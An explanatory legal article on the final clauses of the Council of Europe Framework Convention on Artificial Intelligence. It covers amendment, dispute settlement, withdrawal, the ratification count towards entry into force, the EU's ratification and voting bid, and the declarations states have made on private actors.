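# The final clauses of the Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence: entry into force, accession and reservations

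## The Convention and the rules for amending it, settling disputes and leaving it

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention") is an international treaty on how governments must deal with AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union, but its 46 member states include all 27 EU members. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force. By the end of October 2026 only the European Union and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified it, so no government has yet used its rules on amendment, disputes or withdrawal.

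Article 1 of the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024, treaty series No. 225) states its purpose: activities across the lifecycle of AI systems should be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The explanatory report, an article-by-article commentary issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), describes the aim as applying each state's existing obligations to a new technology, which a state may do through laws it already has. The drafters did not mean to create new human rights.

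A state's obligations depend on who is using the AI. Under Article 3(1)(a), it must apply the Convention to public authorities at every level, including municipalities, and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. Article 3(1)(b) sets a looser duty for all other private activity. The state must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or voluntary. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces this difference to July 2023, when the negotiators dropped draft language that would have covered public and private actors alike.

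### From adoption to ratification

A Council of Europe treaty begins with adoption, when the Committee of Ministers settles the text. The Committee, which is the organisation's decision-making body and has one seat for each member state, adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024. Neither adoption nor signature binds anyone to the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020), a handbook from its Treaty Office, defines signature as an expression of interest in a treaty and of the intention to join it. But a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before joining, unless it has made clear that it will not become a party.

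Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory consents to be bound by the Convention. Some governments call it acceptance or approval, with the same effect. A state or the European Union becomes a Party once it has ratified the Convention and the Convention is in force for it. A state can also become a Party by accession, a single act that doesn't require signing the Convention first, but only if the Committee of Ministers invites it to do so after the Convention has entered into force.

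A state can make two kinds of statement alongside these acts. A reservation excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for that state. The Convention permits only one reservation, which is for federal states. A declaration, as the Convention uses the term, is a statement that the text requires or allows, such as the one on private companies.

The depositary receives these documents and tells other governments about them. The Convention's depositary is the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, though in practice the Treaty Office does the work. The role is mostly clerical, with little power to judge what a state sends in. In December 1975 Turkey ratified seven European treaties and attached to each a statement that it would not carry out the treaty in relation to the Greek Cypriot administration. One of the seven allowed no reservations. The Secretary General at first refused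 to register the ratifications and asked the Committee of Ministers for guidance. The Committee told him to go ahead, on the understanding that registering a reservation has no effect on its validity. According to the Council of Europe's guide, the Treaty Office can now refuse a ratification that comes with a reservation when the treaty forbids reservations. In doubtful cases it consults the state informally. If the state insists, the office registers the reservation and leaves any objection to the other parties.

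### The model behind the final clauses

The drafters took most of the rules in Articles 27 to 36 from the Model Final Clauses that the Committee of Ministers' deputies approved on 5 July 2017. This template replaced one from 1980, which had replaced two from 1962. It is not binding. Its introduction allows drafting committees to adopt different clauses to fit a particular case, and square brackets mark wording that they can adapt.

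The template has articles on signature and entry into force, accession, territory, reservations, denunciation and notifications, but none on amendments, disputes, federal states or the effect of a convention on other treaties. The drafters therefore had to base Articles 27, 28, 29 and 33 on other sources or write their own.

The negotiators' reasons for their choices are hard to establish because they worked out the contested points in confidential drafting sessions. In April 2025 the secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory works, including the positions of the different states, were not open to the public. This is normal for the Council of Europe. In 1965 its Committee of Ministers declined to publish the preparatory works of its treaties and chose instead to issue explanatory reports that would not reveal what each delegation had argued. The explanatory report to the Convention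 is therefore the main public account of the drafters' reasons, but it opens by stating that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the text. Stoyanova would treat it as a supplementary means of interpretation under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and the Convention's articles prevail where the report differs from them.

Article 27(1) allows Parties that already have a treaty on the same matters to keep applying it between themselves, as long as they do not act inconsistently with the Convention's object and purpose. The drafters had trade agreements in mind, among others. Article 27(2) covers EU law separately.

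### Amending the Convention

Amendment under Article 28 involves the Conference of the Parties, which will be formed from representatives of all the Parties once the Convention is in force. The Conference will exchange information, make recommendations and follow how governments apply the treaty. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Within twelve months of entry into force, the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, meaning without a formal vote or sustained objection.

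Any Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties may propose an amendment to the Convention. Suppose Canada, which has signed the Convention but is not a member state, became a Party and proposed changing how often Parties must report on their work. The Secretary General would send the proposal to all the Parties, and the Conference would give the Committee of Ministers its opinion, as it does on all proposals except its own. The Committee would consider both the proposal and the opinion, but it could approve or decline the amendment whatever the Conference advised. If it approved, the text would go back to the Parties for acceptance. The amendment would enter into force on the thirtieth day after all of them had told the Secretary General that they accepted it. If the last acceptance arrived on 1 March, the new rule would apply from 31 March.

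Because that last step requires acceptance by all Parties, each Party has a veto. A Party can block an amendment without voting against it, for instance if its parliament never considers the matter, because Article 28 sets no deadline for acceptance and does not count silence as consent. Other Council of Europe treaties show that this was a choice. The Convention on the Prevention of Terrorism, for example, has a simplified procedure for its technical appendices, under which changes take effect for every party that has not objected.

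An amendment also needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers, where member states vote whether or not they are Parties. The European Union, one of the two that have ratified, has no seat there. If the Convention enters into force with exactly five Parties, at least three of which must be member states, then 42 or 43 of the 46 seats will belong to states that are not Parties in their own name. Those governments could turn down a change that every Party wanted. Canada would have no vote in the Committee either, but no amendment could take effect without its acceptance. Article 28 does not specify a majority for the Committee's decision or give the Parties that sit there a separate say, although they do have one over invitations to accede.

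The Council of Europe's explanatory report defends the unanimity rule but not the Committee's role. It argues that acceptance by all ensures equal participation and lets the Convention develop uniformly. It adds that the procedure is primarily for "relatively minor changes of a procedural and technical character", and that major changes could be made through amending protocols, which are separate treaties that alter an existing one. Article 28 itself does not limit the procedure to minor changes.

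The first argument has some merit. If some Parties had accepted an amendment and others had not, two versions of the Convention would be in force at once, and each government would have to check which one applied between itself and every other. The second argument is weaker, because a protocol does not normally avoid the veto. An amending protocol must be signed and ratified like any other treaty, and under the model clauses it too enters into force only when every party to the parent convention has ratified it. The Council of Europe's own guide says that this "is constraining and can take a long time".

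The guide presents two protocols as exceptions. The 2018 protocol that updates the organisation's data protection convention can enter into force after five years if a significant number of parties have ratified it, but only for those parties. A protocol to the European Landscape Convention could enter into force after two years unless a party objected. Negotiators would have to agree on such a rule each time.

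Adding to the Convention is much easier than amending it. An additional protocol creates new obligations without changing the Convention's text. The Council of Europe's *Modèle de clauses finales pour les conventions, protocoles additionnels et protocoles d'amendement* (2017) explains that such a protocol needs only a set number of ratifications, and suggests five. The Convention's preamble anticipates "further instruments to address specific issues". A group of willing governments could agree on stricter rules for AI in policing, for example, without waiting for the rest, but they could not use an additional protocol to change the definition of an AI system in Article 2 for every party.

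### Settling disputes

If two Parties disagree about what the Convention means or how one of them is applying it, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice. They may choose arbitration or a court, but the explanatory report confirms that the Parties concerned must agree on any procedure. If one Party will accept only negotiation, the other cannot take the dispute to any other forum under the Convention.

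The Parties may also turn to the Conference at any stage, but only by mutual consent and only for consultative help. Its recommendations on interpretation are not binding either, but the Council of Europe's explanatory report treats them as a joint expression of opinion that Parties should take into account in good faith. They could still have some influence, because a government that departs from an interpretation it endorsed will be expected to explain why.

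Article 29 covers only disputes between Parties. A person harmed by an AI system has to use the domestic complaint procedures that Article 14 requires each Party to provide. People in the member states may also have an indirect path to an international court because, as Stoyanova notes, the European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. But the Court would then be ruling on a breach of that convention, not of the AI Convention.

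### Leaving the Convention

Under Article 35, any Party may denounce the Convention, or formally withdraw from it, at any time by notifying the Secretary General, and it need not give reasons. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after the end of a three-month period, which starts when the Secretary General receives the notice. If the notice arrives on 10 January, the three months end on 10 April and the state ceases to be a Party on 1 May. A notice received on 31 January would also take effect on 1 May. The explanatory report gives the delay as three months, but in practice it is between three and four.

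The model clauses leave the length of the period open and suggest three, six or twelve months, and the drafters chose the shortest. Leaving the European Convention on Human Rights is harder. Under its exit clause, the Council of Europe's *Article 58 denunciation*, a state can withdraw only after five years as a party and with six months' notice, and it remains answerable for violations it committed before the withdrawal took effect. Article 35 of the AI Convention sets no minimum time as a party and leaves past conduct to general treaty law. The formalities are also light, since the Council of Europe's *Model Instrument of Denunciation of a Treaty* is a short form to be signed by a head of state, head of government or foreign minister.

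A Party can leave the Convention easily, but the others cannot force it out for blocking an amendment. The nearest thing to a sanction is Article 23(8), which allows the Conference to restrict a member state's part in its work if the Council of Europe expels that state for a serious violation of the Council's founding principles. Similar measures are possible against a non-member. In either case the state remains a Party, and on the wording of Article 28, any amendment still needs its acceptance.

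Article 36 requires the depositary to give notice of signatures, ratifications, accessions, dates of entry into force, amendments, reservations, denunciations and the declarations on private companies. The drafters added the last item to the standard list. The notices go to all member states, the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text, the European Union and any state invited to accede. They also go to "contracting States", a term that the Council of Europe added to its model to include states that have ratified a treaty not yet in force for them. Bosnia and Herzegovina is in that position now. The Treaty Office sends its notices electronically once a week and publishes them online.

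## Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification and the count towards entry into force

On 28 October 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first Council of Europe member state to ratify the Convention. The European Union had ratified it on 15 May, so there are now two ratifications. Three more signatories, including at least two member states, must ratify the Convention before it can enter into force.

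### Bosnia and Herzegovina's route to ratification

The process took a little over sixteen months. In June 2025 the country's government, the Council of Ministers, approved the plan to join and authorised the Ministry for Human Rights and Refugees to sign. The Council's press release, *Councill of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session* (2025), is dated 11 June. *BiH to join Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the national news agency FENA, puts the session a day later. The Council also decided that, after signing, the ministry would send the papers to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs so that ratification could begin.

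The Convention applies to public authorities at every level, and power in Bosnia and Herzegovina is unusually dispersed. Two largely self-governing Entities, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Republika Srpska, run most domestic policy. The Federation has ten cantons, each with its own government, and the Brčko District is governed separately from both Entities. An AI system in a school or hospital will often fall under one of these authorities rather than the state. The Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina reported favourable opinions on the text from ministries at state, Entity and cantonal level and from Brčko. Those opinions do not oblige a canton to change its laws, but they make it harder for a canton to object later that it was not consulted.

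The government overstated the effect of signature when it announced that signing would oblige the country to pass new laws and bring existing ones into line. Signature creates no such duty. Even ratification may require less new legislation than the announcement implied, because Bosnia and Herzegovina could rely partly on existing general laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, where they already cover the Convention's principles.

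Bosnia and Herzegovina's minister for human rights and refugees, Sevlid Hurtić, signed the convention in Strasbourg on 9 December 2025. This made the country the 18th signatory, according to the Council of Europe (2025), but not a party, although FENA's *BiH joins Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI* (2025) described the signing as "formally joining" the treaty.

Under Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, the three-member Presidency needs the consent of the Parliamentary Assembly to ratify treaties. On 30 June 2026, the agenda of the Assembly's lower chamber, the House of Representatives, included the ratification of an EU funding agreement, agreements with France and South Korea, and Council of Europe conventions, according to the public broadcaster Federalna's *Počela sjednica Predstavničkog doma PSBiH, na dnevnom redu više zakonskih prijedloga* (2026). The AI Convention may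 well have been one of these conventions, since the country ratified three Council of Europe conventions together four months later.

Decisions there normally need enough votes from each Entity as well as an overall majority. That same day, the upper chamber, the House of Peoples, sent the government's annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 to its leadership for further negotiation because they lacked an Entity majority, according to Federalna's *Održana sjednica Doma naroda Parlamentarne skupštine BiH* (2026). Consent to a treaty could stall in the same way if only one Entity supported it.

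The depositary's monthly list, the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), shows that the other two ratifications of 28 October were of treaties on trafficking in human organs and on the protection of lawyers. The grouping suggests that the country was working through several Council of Europe treaties at once and had not singled out the AI Convention.

Bosnia and Herzegovina also had to make its declaration on private companies by the time it ratified on 28 October. Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to make this declaration when it signs or ratifies, and the country made no declaration or reservation when it signed, according to the Dutch government's change log for the treaty. Ratification was also its last opportunity to make a reservation under the federal clause, which a state can make only at those same two times. The depositary's monthly list does not show whether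 the country made either, because it records signatures and ratifications without the accompanying statements.

### Which ratifications count

Article 30(2) makes the Convention subject to ratification, acceptance or approval, and requires signatories to deposit the instrument recording this with the Secretary General. Some Council of Europe treaties let a state bind itself by signature alone, but this one does not. A state counts towards entry into force only once it has deposited its instrument, which may happen months after its parliament votes in favour, for instance if the government waits until it has changed domestic law.

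Article 30(3) requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, before the Convention can enter into force. The only reason the explanatory report gives for the member-state minimum is that it follows the organisation's usual treaty practice. The minimum prevents non-member governments from bringing a Council of Europe treaty into force largely among themselves.

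The European Union counts towards the five ratifications required because it is a signatory, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because it is not a member. Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards both. Three more ratifications are needed, one of which could come from a non-member state.

If Norway, Iceland and Japan ratified next, the total would be five, including three member states, and both conditions would be met. If Norway, Canada and Japan ratified instead, the total would again be five, but only two would be member states. The Convention could not enter into force until another member state ratified, and it would then start with six Parties. Ratifications from outside Europe can therefore fill at most one of the three remaining places.

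Size makes no difference. San Marino's ratification would count for exactly as much as the United Kingdom's.

An EU member state that signed and ratified would also count, because Article 30 contains no rule against counting both the Union and its members. The Paris Agreement on climate change, by contrast, does not count a ratification by the Union in addition to those of its members. No member state has signed the AI convention, because the Union negotiated and joined on matters that its own law covers.

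### Working out the date

The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since both conditions were met. If the fifth signatory deposited its ratification on 10 March 2027, and at least three of the five were member states, the three months would end on 10 June and the Convention would enter into force on 1 July 2027.

Equivalently, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the fourth month after the month of the decisive deposit. A deposit on any day in March means entry into force on 1 July, while a deposit on 1 April means 1 August. A government that missed the end of March by a day would therefore delay entry into force by a month.

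The date of entry into force depends only on the last deposit needed. If three member states deposited their ratifications on 9, 15 and 22 December 2026, the three months would run from 22 December to 22 March, and the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, now the earliest possible date. If the third state waited until February, the Convention would enter into force on 1 June.

The first five to ratify would all become Parties on the same day, regardless of when each ratified. The European Union and Bosnia and Herzegovina have therefore gained no earlier rights or duties under the Convention itself by ratifying early. Until it enters into force, they need only avoid defeating its object and purpose, as signatories must.

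Under Article 30(4), each later signatory has its own three-month period, which starts when it deposits its ratification. If the treaty entered into force on 1 July 2027, as in the earlier example, and the United Kingdom deposited its ratification on 20 September 2027, it would become a Party on 1 January 2028. The same rule covers a state that ratifies after the decisive deposit but before the treaty enters into force. A state that deposited its ratification on 5 May 2027 would become a Party on 1 September, not 1 July.

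These dates also determine when reports are due under Article 24, which requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a Party and regularly after that. With entry into force on 1 July 2027, the first reports would be due by the middle of 2029, and the United Kingdom's by the beginning of 2030. Until then, the Conference may receive little information from governments that have not ratified, although, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters strongly encouraged Parties to invite other signatories to share what they are doing.

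### The 21 signatories

No further ratification had appeared by the start of December 2026. The November edition of the depositary's list, the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), has no entry for the Convention, and the Treaty Office's home page showed no ratification among its recent highlights on 2 December. The dates below come from the Dutch government's treaty register, except the date of Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification, which comes from the depositary's October list.

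| Signatory | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| **Member states (15)** | | |
| Andorra | 5 September 2024 | – |
| Georgia | 5 September 2024 | – |
| Iceland | 5 September 2024 | – |
| Moldova | 5 September 2024 | – |
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | – |
| San Marino | 5 September 2024 | – |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | – |
| Montenegro | 5 November 2024 | – |
| Liechtenstein | 27 February 2025 | – |
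| Switzerland | 27 March 2025 | – |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | – |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 9 December 2025 | 28 October 2026 |
| Armenia | 27 January 2026 | – |
| North Macedonia | 8 May 2026 | – |
| Albania | 15 June 2026 | – |
| **Non-member states (5)** | | |
| Israel | 5 September 2024 | – |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | – |
| Canada | 11 February 2025 | – |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | – |
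| Uruguay | 2 September 2025 | – |
| **European Union** | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 |

Ten of the 21 signatories signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. The other eleven followed over the next 21 months, ending with Albania, whose signature the Council of Europe (2026) announced as the 21st.

All 15 member states in the table are outside the European Union, so they could sign without raising the question of EU powers. Of the Council of Europe's 19 non-EU members, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed. Signatures are no longer the main obstacle, because 14 member states have signed without ratifying, and ratification by two of them would meet the second condition.

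Several of those fourteen are candidates for EU membership, among them Albania, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. To join, they will have to align their laws with the EU's AI Act, and much of that work would also help them carry out the Convention. This ought to make ratification easier for them than for a state that has to design its own approach, though it does not give them a reason to ratify quickly.

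### Norway, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Ukraine and Moldova

Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the Convention before Norway, the United Kingdom and Moldova, although it signed fifteen months after them. Those three signed more than two years ago, but neither the Dutch register of the treaty, whose latest entry is Albania's signature of June 2026, nor the depositary's lists for October and November show a ratification by any of them. These sources also show none by Switzerland or Ukraine, which signed in the spring of 2025.

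Norway and Ukraine made their declarations on private companies when they signed. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Moldova did not, so each will have to decide how to treat companies before depositing its ratification. That decision may take longer than the vote in parliament, because it determines how the Convention will affect businesses.

Domestic procedures vary a good deal. In the United Kingdom, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. If neither House objects in that time, the government may ratify without a parliamentary vote. This procedure could be finished within a couple of months, but British governments do not normally ratify a treaty until domestic law complies with it, which can take much longer.

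In Norway, the government ratifies treaties, but Article 26 of the constitution requires the consent of parliament, the Storting, for treaties that are of special importance or require new legislation. In Ukraine and Moldova, parliament consents by passing a law.

Moldova recently completed this process for another Council of Europe treaty. According to the Council of Europe, it ratified the convention that sets up an international claims commission for Ukraine on 6 October 2026. That treaty is number 229 in the organisation's series and the AI Convention is number 225, so Moldova ratified the newer one first. The most likely explanation is that Moldova gave the claims commission political priority because it concerns a war on Moldova's border.

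Switzerland will probably be slower. Its government, the Federal Council, decided in February 2025 that the country should ratify, and asked for a draft of the necessary legal changes by the end of 2026. That draft was meant only to open a public consultation, after which Parliament must approve the treaty. If the treaty involves important changes to the law, 50,000 voters can demand a referendum. On that timetable, Switzerland is very unlikely to deposit its instrument of ratification in the first months of 2027.

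### How the pace compares

Like the AI convention, the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention, was an early attempt to write binding human rights rules for a fast-moving technology. It also needed five ratifications to enter into force, but its requirement that four come from member states was stricter. It opened for signature on 4 April 1997 and entered into force on 1 December 1999, just under 32 months later.

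The AI Convention would take almost exactly as long as the Oviedo Convention if it entered into force on 1 May 2027. For that, the last ratification needed would have to be deposited in January. A deposit in December 2026 would make it a month faster, and one in March 2027 would make it two months slower. Three ratifications are still missing, so a slower start looks more likely, but the Convention is not yet unusually late.

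Quick entry into force would be weak evidence of how widely governments will eventually accept the treaty. Almost three decades after the Oviedo Convention opened for signature, 29 states had ratified it. Germany had not signed because it found the text too permissive, and neither had the United Kingdom, because it found the text too restrictive.

The AI Convention did not enter into force on 1 November 2025, contrary to an August 2025 update at the head of *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), an article on the website of the AI auditing company BABL AI. The update listed the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified, but none of them had, and France had not signed. For the Convention to enter into force on that date, the last ratification needed would have had to be deposited in July 2025, when there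 were 16 signatories and no ratifications. The first ratification, by the European Union, came more than six months after 1 November 2025.

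## The European Union's ratification and the declarations made so far

The European Union signed the Convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026. None of its 27 member states has signed. The Convention allows them to join, but they have not done so because the EU's institutions concluded that only the Union has the power to join. This rules out more than half of the Council of Europe's member states as sources of the missing ratifications.

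### The Union's route to ratification

When the Union joins a treaty, the European Commission negotiates it and proposes each step, and the Council of the European Union ("the EU Council") decides. The EU Council consists of ministers from the 27 member governments and is not part of the Council of Europe. The European Parliament must also consent if the treaty covers a field in which Parliament helps make EU law, as this one does.

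The European Commission took the first formal step towards signature with its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) of 26 June. The EU Council approved signature on 28 August, eight days before the ceremony in Vilnius. Twenty-four governments voted in favour and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024).

On 3 June 2025 the European Commission asked the EU Council to "conclude" the treaty, which is the EU's term for ratifying it (*Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). All the governments voted in July to request the European Parliament's consent (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025). Parliament could accept or refuse the treaty but not change it. Its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties recommended acceptance on 27 January 2026, by 77 votes to 19 with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament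 consented on 11 March, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions.

The committees did not expect ratification to require much new EU law. In the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), they described the Convention as an international baseline and argued that EU law already offered more protection, especially through the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI systems. For example, the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, while the Convention has no explicit rule on human oversight.

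The EU Council approved the Convention on 21 April 2026, and the Union deposited its ratification on 15 May in Chișinău, during a session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026).

### Why only the Union joined

The EU can act only where its members have given it the power, or competence, to do so. It joins a treaty alone when it has exclusive competence over the subject, but when it shares competence with its members, they often all join too.

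The European Commission argued that the Union had exclusive competence to conclude the Convention. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the Union this competence when an agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The EU's Court of Justice has applied this test to areas that EU law already covers to a large extent. The Commission pointed out that the Convention and the AI Act both deal with public and private actors, take their definition of an AI system from the same source, and exclude national security and much research.

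The Council of the European Union agreed, and also relied on EU laws on data protection, discrimination, online platforms, political advertising and product safety. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), it concluded that "only the Union should become a party to the Convention".

In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's 2024 vote, Portugal disputed that the Union alone had competence. The Convention lets a Party leave out activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Portugal argued that this condition made the exclusion incomplete. Since national security remains the responsibility of each EU member state, it considered that the Union and its members shared competence.

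The objection has some merit but applies narrowly. The Council of Europe's explanatory report traces the remaining duties on national security to other treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, which already bind every EU government. The EU Council also told the Commission to take no position on national security in the Conference of the Parties. In any case, Portugal had no veto, because the EU Council could decide by qualified majority.

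Once the Convention is in force, it will bind EU governments even if they have not joined it themselves, because EU law makes the Union's agreements binding on its members. France, for example, has not signed the Convention, but French authorities will have to comply with it. France will owe that duty to the Union, and the Union will be responsible to the other Parties. The drafters also counted supranational bodies as public authorities, so the Convention will cover the Union's own agencies.

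The three member-state ratifications that the Convention requires must therefore come from the 19 member states outside the EU. Bosnia and Herzegovina supplied the first on 28 October 2026, according to the depositary's list for that month. Moldova may be a candidate for another. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) says that Moldova and two signatories that are not member states, Canada and Israel, reported efforts to speed up ratification and adapt their domestic rules at an April meeting of the committee that promotes the Convention. The committee elected a Spanish chair, and six of the nine people on its steering bureau come from EU member states that are not expected to ratify.

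### The Union's bid for 27 votes

The EU governments worried mainly about influence, because the Union, as a single Party, might have only one vote in the Conference of the Parties, the same as a small state such as San Marino. The Commission's draft decision of June 2024 did not mention votes, and the governments added the subject. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) set the aim of obtaining 27 votes, one for each EU member state. The Commission would cast them all after coordinating with the governments, each of which could send one representative with the Union's delegation.

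Under the usual formula, used in the Paris Agreement, the Union has as many votes as it has member states that are parties. No EU member state will be a Party to the AI Convention, so this formula would give the Union no votes, and it has to ask for 27. The Conference must adopt its voting rules by consensus, so any Party can block this request. If the request succeeded and the Convention started with the Union and four states, the Union would hold 27 of the 31 votes.

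If the bid fails, the Commission is supposed to propose that EU member states join "alongside the Union". It was reluctant to promise this, and in August 2024 it agreed only to "consider other appropriate courses of action" and defended its right to decide what to propose. France replied that it would watch closely whether the Commission kept to the agreed steps. By June 2025 the Commission had accepted that it "will propose" that member states join.

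This fallback cannot help bring the Convention into force. The Union will learn whether it has 27 votes only when the Conference settles its rules, which will happen after the five ratifications needed for entry into force. The EU Council's decisions also use the word "accede", but accession under the Convention is for invited states outside the Council of Europe. EU member states belong to the Council of Europe, so they would sign and ratify instead.

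### EU law between the Parties

Article 27(2) requires EU member states that are Parties to apply EU rules in their relations with each other on matters the Convention covers. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives "EU rules" a broad meaning that includes legislation, administrative provisions and court decisions.

If France and Germany had both ratified and disagreed about recruitment software that a German company sold in France, they would apply the AI Act and take the dispute to the EU's courts. This part of the article currently applies to no one, because no EU member state has joined. It would become important if the Union failed to get its 27 votes and the 27 governments ratified individually instead.

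The article extends the same treatment to other Parties as far as EU rules bind them. The drafters had in mind states that take part in the EU's internal market. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein do so through the European Economic Area (EEA), and EU laws bind them once those laws are incorporated into the EEA Agreement. All three have signed the Convention. The same treatment does not extend to a government that merely copies the AI Act into its own law, as a candidate for EU membership might, because the EU rules do not yet bind it.

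However, EU rules may not defeat the Convention's object and purpose, and the Convention still applies in full between these states and other Parties. If Japan became a Party, it could hold Norway or the Union to the whole text. Neither could, for instance, excuse a failure to provide remedies by saying that EU law did not require them.

Lawyers call such a provision a disconnection clause. This one has attracted little published criticism, but such clauses are controversial. Critics usually object that they split a treaty in two, with one set of rules inside a bloc and another outside it, and let the bloc's law diverge from what the other parties agreed. When the EU obtained similar clauses in three Council of Europe conventions in 2005, it replied that it wanted only to reflect its own structure and did not seek to reduce other parties' rights. The drafters of the AI Convention gave much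 the same answer, stressing that the treaty would apply in full towards other parties.

That answer is fairly persuasive for this treaty, because most of the Convention's duties concern how a government protects people from AI systems rather than what it owes other governments. A clause about relations between Parties leaves those duties largely unaffected. The answer is weaker on enforcement, because if EU law did fall below the Convention's standard, no court would have automatic jurisdiction under the Convention to rule on the conflict.

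### Three declarations on private companies

For private activity such as a bank's credit scoring, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party choose between applying Chapters II to VI of the Convention and taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters, which contain most of the Convention's substance, cover general obligations, principles on matters such as transparency and discrimination, remedies, risk assessment and implementation. The Dutch government's treaty register contains three declarations, each taking a different approach.

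Norway made the broadest commitment when it signed, undertaking to hold private actors to all the requirements of Chapters II to VI. It did not name a law through which it would do this or exclude any kind of activity.

The Union chose the same option when it ratified but tied it to the AI Act, noting that other EU laws may also contribute. Its declaration covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. The Convention refers to activities throughout a system's lifecycle, which, according to its drafters, runs from planning and design to retirement. A company that develops a system in the EU solely for customers elsewhere might therefore fall outside the Union's declaration, though Norway's would cover the same work done in Norway.

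The reference to the AI Act also makes the commitment specific. The Act prohibits some uses, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and sets far fewer for most others. This is compatible with the Convention in principle, since Article 1(2) calls for measures graded by the severity and probability of harm. But the Union has in effect declared its existing grading to be the right one.

Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration repeats the Convention's wording without identifying any measures. This satisfies the requirement to choose, but other governments can learn very little from it about how Ukraine will deal with companies. Ukraine's choice also shows that candidates for EU membership need not follow the Union's approach, even though they must adopt the AI Act before they join.

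### A reservation under another name?

The Convention bans all reservations except the one for federal states. Ukraine's declaration nevertheless keeps Chapters II to VI from applying directly to private companies, an effect that a government might otherwise have sought through a reservation. Calling the statement a declaration does not settle whether it is a reservation, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation as a statement, "however phrased or named", that excludes or modifies the legal effect of a provision.

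The drafting history supports the comparison, because Stoyanova found that the early drafts covered companies directly, and the choice replaced that coverage. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, unanimously backed the draft treaty in April 2024 but regretted the imbalance between the two sectors, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*.

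A state normally cannot add a reservation after it has joined a treaty, but a Party may amend its declaration on companies at any time. The drafters expected that governments that chose other measures would develop their approaches as their regulation of companies evolved. The rule does not prevent a change in the opposite direction, so Norway could ratify on its present terms and later switch to Ukraine's option.

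Arguably, Ukraine has not excluded anything that the Convention would otherwise impose. Article 3(1)(b) requires every Party to address the risks and impacts of private AI, and offers two ways of doing so. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this duty is binding, and a government must adopt or maintain measures, not merely acknowledge the risks. Each Party must also report on what it has done about private actors, and may not use its choice to limit its other human rights obligations. The International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, similarly concluded in its 2011 guide on reservations that a statement choosing between options offered by a treaty is not a reservation.

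Suppose a private employer uses software that systematically rejects women. If Norway becomes a Party, it will have to apply the Convention's rules on documentation, complaints and risk assessment to that employer. Ukraine would have to take suitable measures against the discrimination, but it could rely on its general equality law and official guidance. A rejected woman might get the same protection in both countries, but in Ukraine she would have a weaker basis for arguing that the Convention required a particular safeguard. If Ukraine did nothing, it would breach the Convention. A valid reservation to Article 3(1)(b) would have allowed it to do nothing without a breach.

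The reply is right that the declaration is not legally a reservation. The critics have a better case on its practical effect, because "appropriate" is a loose standard and the explanatory report allows voluntary measures. But even the stricter option is less demanding than it looks, and Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because governments have wide discretion under both. The difference will depend largely on how closely the Conference of the Parties examines the declarations, which its mandate covers along with reservations.

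### Territory

Article 32 allows a state or the Union to specify, when it signs or ratifies, the territories to which the Convention will apply, and to add others later. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, excluding part of a country without a valid reason, for example a different legal status or legal system, would be incompatible with the Convention's object and purpose.

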